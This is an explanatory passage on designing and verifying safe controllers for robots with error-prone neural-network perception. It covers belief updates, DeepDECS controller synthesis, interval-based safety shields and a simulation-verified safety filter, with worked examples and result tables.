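When the controller is fixed, verification looks for the worst case over the choices the model leaves open. An algorithm that designs a controller treats some of those choices as the robot's and picks the safest ones. Standard MDP algorithms let each choice depend on the true state, which a robot with a camera cannot observe directly.

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to drive through a doorway that is clear with probability 0.5. A controller that knew the true state would enter only if the doorway were clear, so it would never hit anything. The robot's network reports "clear" for 80% of images of a clear doorway and 30% of images of a blocked one. If the robot enters whenever the network reports "clear", it drives into a blocked doorway 15% of the time, although the collision probability in the MDP is zero.

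A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP that also contains the robot's observations. For each true state it has the probability of every observation, which is what a perception table provides. The robot may base its choices only on its past actions and observations. It can summarise them in a belief, which gives the probability of each true state in light of everything the robot has seen and done. After an action a and a network output ŝ, the new belief is

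b′(s′) ∝ P(ŝ | s′) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action moves the robot from s to s′, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. In the doorway example, one "clear" output raises the probability that the doorway is clear from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15) = 0.73. A second one raises it to 0.88, so a robot that waits for more evidence can be safer than one that acts on a single image.

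### Designing a controller around the error table

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a design method called DeepDECS. An earlier version appeared as *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022). DeepDECS controllers react to the network's latest output and to run-time checks on that output, without tracking beliefs. The method keeps doubtful images, which TaxiNet's run-time guard discarded, and lets the controller respond more cautiously.

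The researchers used two checks. One passes if the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. The other passes if no small change to the input would alter the output. DeepDECS sorts the test data by the results of the checks and counts the network's errors in each group.

Their first case study is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. The network predicts whether the two are on a collision course. With the confidence check alone, 49,000 test samples give these probabilities:

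| True situation | "Collision", check passed | "Collision", check failed | "No collision", check passed | "No collision", check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 0.410 | 0.496 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Not on a collision course | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.579 | 0.198 |

(These follow the paper's formula. Its worked example divides by the size of each group instead.)

A "no collision" output that passes the check is 18 times as likely when the way is clear as when it is not, while one that fails the check is only about three times as likely.

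DeepDECS puts these probabilities into a Markov chain in which the controller's decisions are unknown parameters, such as the probability of waiting after each combination of output and check result. Each parameter stays the same whatever the true situation is, so the controller cannot use information that the robot lacks. A search then tries different parameter values, and PRISM computes the collision probability and journey time for each set.

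In the robot's model, the other agent is present with probability 0.8 and is then on a collision course with probability 0.25. Each wait takes five seconds, after which the robot looks again. Multiplying out the published probabilities, and counting a collision only if the other agent is present, gives these results for one waypoint:

| Rule | Collision probability | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|
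| Always proceed | 0.200 | 0 s |
| Wait after "collision" | 0.028 | 2.3 s |
| Wait unless the output is "no collision" and passes the check | 0.012 | 4.0 s |
| No check: wait after "collision" and after 83% of "no collision" outputs | 0.012 | 12.6 s |

The check cuts the waiting time by two thirds at the same level of safety. These figures assume that repeated looks are independent, as the TaxiNet model does for its retries.

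Calinescu and colleagues required a collision-free journey with probability at least 0.9 and looked for the best trade-offs between safety and time. Either check alone improved the trade-offs considerably. Using both improved them a little more, though they remained worse than with perfect perception. For comparison, they also designed controllers as if the network were always right. Only two of these designs were predicted to meet the requirement, and the actual results differed from the predictions.

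The second case study is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from data such as eye movements and heart rate. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, and should keep both risk and nuisance low over a 45-minute trip. With two checks there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible controllers, so the researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which took five hours on five processors. The confidence check helped much more than the robustness check, and using both was almost no better than using the confidence check alone. The checks took 0.2 to 110 milliseconds per prediction.

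Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the check's result. This holds when the probabilities are exact. When they are estimated from a finite test set, each new check splits the data into smaller groups, and a chance pattern in a small group can look like useful information.

For the same reason, their claim that the controllers are guaranteed to meet the requirements holds only for the Markov chain, whose probabilities are observed frequencies with no intervals around them. Picking the best of thousands of controllers also tends to favour those that benefit from errors in the table. The researchers acknowledge that the test data must represent the operating conditions. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method so the system can compute a new controller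 during operation when its network changes.

Calinescu and colleagues considered using a POMDP but found that existing model checkers could not design POMDP controllers for such combinations of requirements.

### A shield that allows for uncertain error rates

A shield leaves the existing controller in place and blocks any action that could be unsafe. Scarbro and Mangal build one for robots whose dynamics are known but whose perception error rates are estimated from a finite set of labelled images.

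They start with a shield for a robot that knows its true state. Given a set C of safe states, this shield allows an action only if the next state will also be in C with probability at least γ. For a robot that has only a belief b, they calculate the probability that this shield would allow the action in the true state:

φₐ(b) = sum of b(s) over all states s in which the shield allows a.

If the error rates were known exactly, the robot could take the action whenever φₐ(b) is at least some threshold β. But the data only give intervals for the error rates, so many beliefs b are consistent with the same observations. The new shield allows the action only if φₐ(b) ≥ β for all of these beliefs.

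Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states, which we can take to be a clear doorway and a blocked one. Suppose the probability that the doorway is clear is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. When the doorway is clear, the data give a probability between 0.65 and 0.95 for a "clear" output and between 0.10 and 0.30 for a "blocked" output. These two probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of a "clear" output must be between 0.7 and 0.9. When the doorway is blocked, the same reasoning gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 for a "clear" output.

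The network now reports "clear". The least favourable combination is a low initial belief, a low rate of correct "clear" outputs and a high rate of false ones:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

The most favourable combination is the opposite:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871.

Repeating the calculation for a second "clear" output gives the last row of this table. The single belief uses the midpoint of every interval.

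| "Clear" outputs so far | Single belief | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

When β is 0.6 and entering is safe only if the doorway is clear, a shield that uses the single belief lets the robot enter after one "clear" output. The interval shield makes it wait for a second "clear" output. When β is 0.95, the single-belief shield requires four "clear" outputs in a row and the interval shield requires six.

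With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to track, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal instead store only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state, and call the resulting set of beliefs an envelope. They update each limit by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear formulas. To make the belief update linear, they replace its products of unknown quantities with linear inequalities, like those that Akinwande and colleagues used for their image generator, and remove its division with a change of variables. The envelope always contains every belief that the intervals allow, so this simplification can block safe actions but cannot permit an action that the exact set would block.

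### The guarantee and its horizon

Scarbro and Mangal's theorem is a nested guarantee for a run of H steps:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs [ the robot stays in C for H steps ] ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ.

With confidence λ, all the intervals are correct. If they are, the perfect-perception shield would have allowed the chosen action with probability at least β. Any action it allows keeps the robot in C with probability at least γ, so the robot stays in C at each step with probability at least βγ.

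The theorem holds only if the robot starts in C, the finite model of its motion is correct, and every action comes from the shield. It therefore does not cover a robot that has to act when the shield has blocked every action. In practice, that robot needs a fallback, such as stopping, and the analyst has to show separately that the fallback is safe.

The bound falls quickly as runs get longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is 0.358 for 20 steps and 0.277 for 25. Guaranteeing 0.99 over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9995, and few actions would meet that threshold if perception is poor. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues write in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) that earlier POMDP shields dealt only with almost-sure safety over an unlimited horizon.

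The belief update also treats successive outputs as independent evidence. Suppose the detector in the fog example, which had an average miss rate of 18%, reports "no obstacle" in 95% of images of a clear road. If the initial probability of an obstacle is 0.5 and misses are independent, five "no obstacle" outputs in a row reduce that probability to 0.0002. If any fog lasts for the whole trip, the true probability is 0.07, about 300 times higher. An interval around the average miss rate does not correct this error.

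### Four test systems

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated systems with a controller trained by reinforcement learning:

| System | True states | Possible outputs | Steps per run | Source of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 20 | Real images |
| Obstacle: a robot on a grid | 50 | 3 | 25 | Specified by hand |
| CartPole: a cart balancing a pole | 82 | 82 | 15 | A network trained for the test |
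| Refuel: a grid robot with limited fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 | Specified by hand |

If the shield blocks the controller's action, the robot takes a random permitted action instead. A run ends in failure, gets stuck because no permitted action is left, or finishes safely. Besides the envelope, the researchers tested four other shields:

- The sampling shield follows 500 possible beliefs instead of the whole envelope, so it may miss the worst one.
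- The single-belief shield uses point estimates of the error rates.
- The latest-output shield also uses point estimates but ignores earlier outputs.
- The possible-states shield, an earlier method by Carr and colleagues, tracks which states are possible but ignores their probabilities.

The next table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order. Each entry covers 200 runs at the threshold with the fewest failures. For each run, the error rates were drawn at random from the intervals.

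| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too large | Too large |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Latest output | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Possible states | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too large |

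On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the envelope fails less often than the single-belief shield. The two shields with even fewer failures never finish a run. The possible-states shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49, and on TaxiNet every action is always ruled out by some possible state. On CartPole, the output almost identifies the state, so every shield works about equally well.

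The envelope's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. On TaxiNet, the envelope's failure rate was 25.5% at a threshold of 0.90 but 34% at the stricter threshold of 0.95, so the lower figure may be partly due to chance. In a separate TaxiNet experiment with error rates chosen to cause failures, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief. But the single-belief shield finished 70% of runs safely, compared with 53.5% for the envelope.

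Simpler shields also do better when thresholds are chosen to maximise the number of safe finishes. The single-belief shield finishes 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the envelope. On Refuel, the latest-output shield finishes 97% of runs with 3% failures. The published tables include no runs without a shield, so they do not show how much any shield improves the controller's safety.

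The formal guarantee is far below the observed results. At a threshold of 0.95, the guarantee is 0.358 for TaxiNet, where 66% of runs avoided failure, and 0.277 for Obstacle, where 94% did. Both percentages include stuck runs.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield from the 2025 study, using simulated TaxiNet images. For each image, the conformal shield uses a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. With that probability set to 99.5%, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

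Computing time limits the sound version to small models. One TaxiNet decision took 83 milliseconds with the envelope, 21 with sampling and 0.009 with a single belief. The envelope was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 or 344. Sampling worked on all four systems, taking 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel, but it has not been proven sound.

### A learned filter verified by simulation

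A neural network can replace the envelope in larger systems, but its output then needs separate verification. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) does this for a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The car is uncertain about the person's intentions, not about its camera. Its belief covers whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, and which of nine points they are heading for. Including the positions and motion of the car and the person, the full state has 18 dimensions. A network estimates how safe each state is, and a filter replaces the car's planned action with a safer one when that estimate falls too low.

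Hu simulated 20,000 ten-second runs from random starting states that the filter considered safe, and 438 ended in failure. From this count, conformal prediction guarantees with 99.999% confidence that a run from such a state is safe with probability at least 97.34%. In 338 of the failures, the person had moved in a way the car's belief had ruled out. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting states likely to lead to this. It rejected 4.67% of the states in a test set. Another 20,000 runs from states it accepted produced 107 failures, which raised the guaranteed probability to 99.21%.

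Testing whole runs accounts for any dependence between errors, but the guarantee covers only one simulated person, who follows a fixed strategy that Hu trained to mislead the car. Hu would have to repeat the runs after any change to the car's driving policy, whereas Scarbro and Mangal's error intervals can still apply to a new controller.
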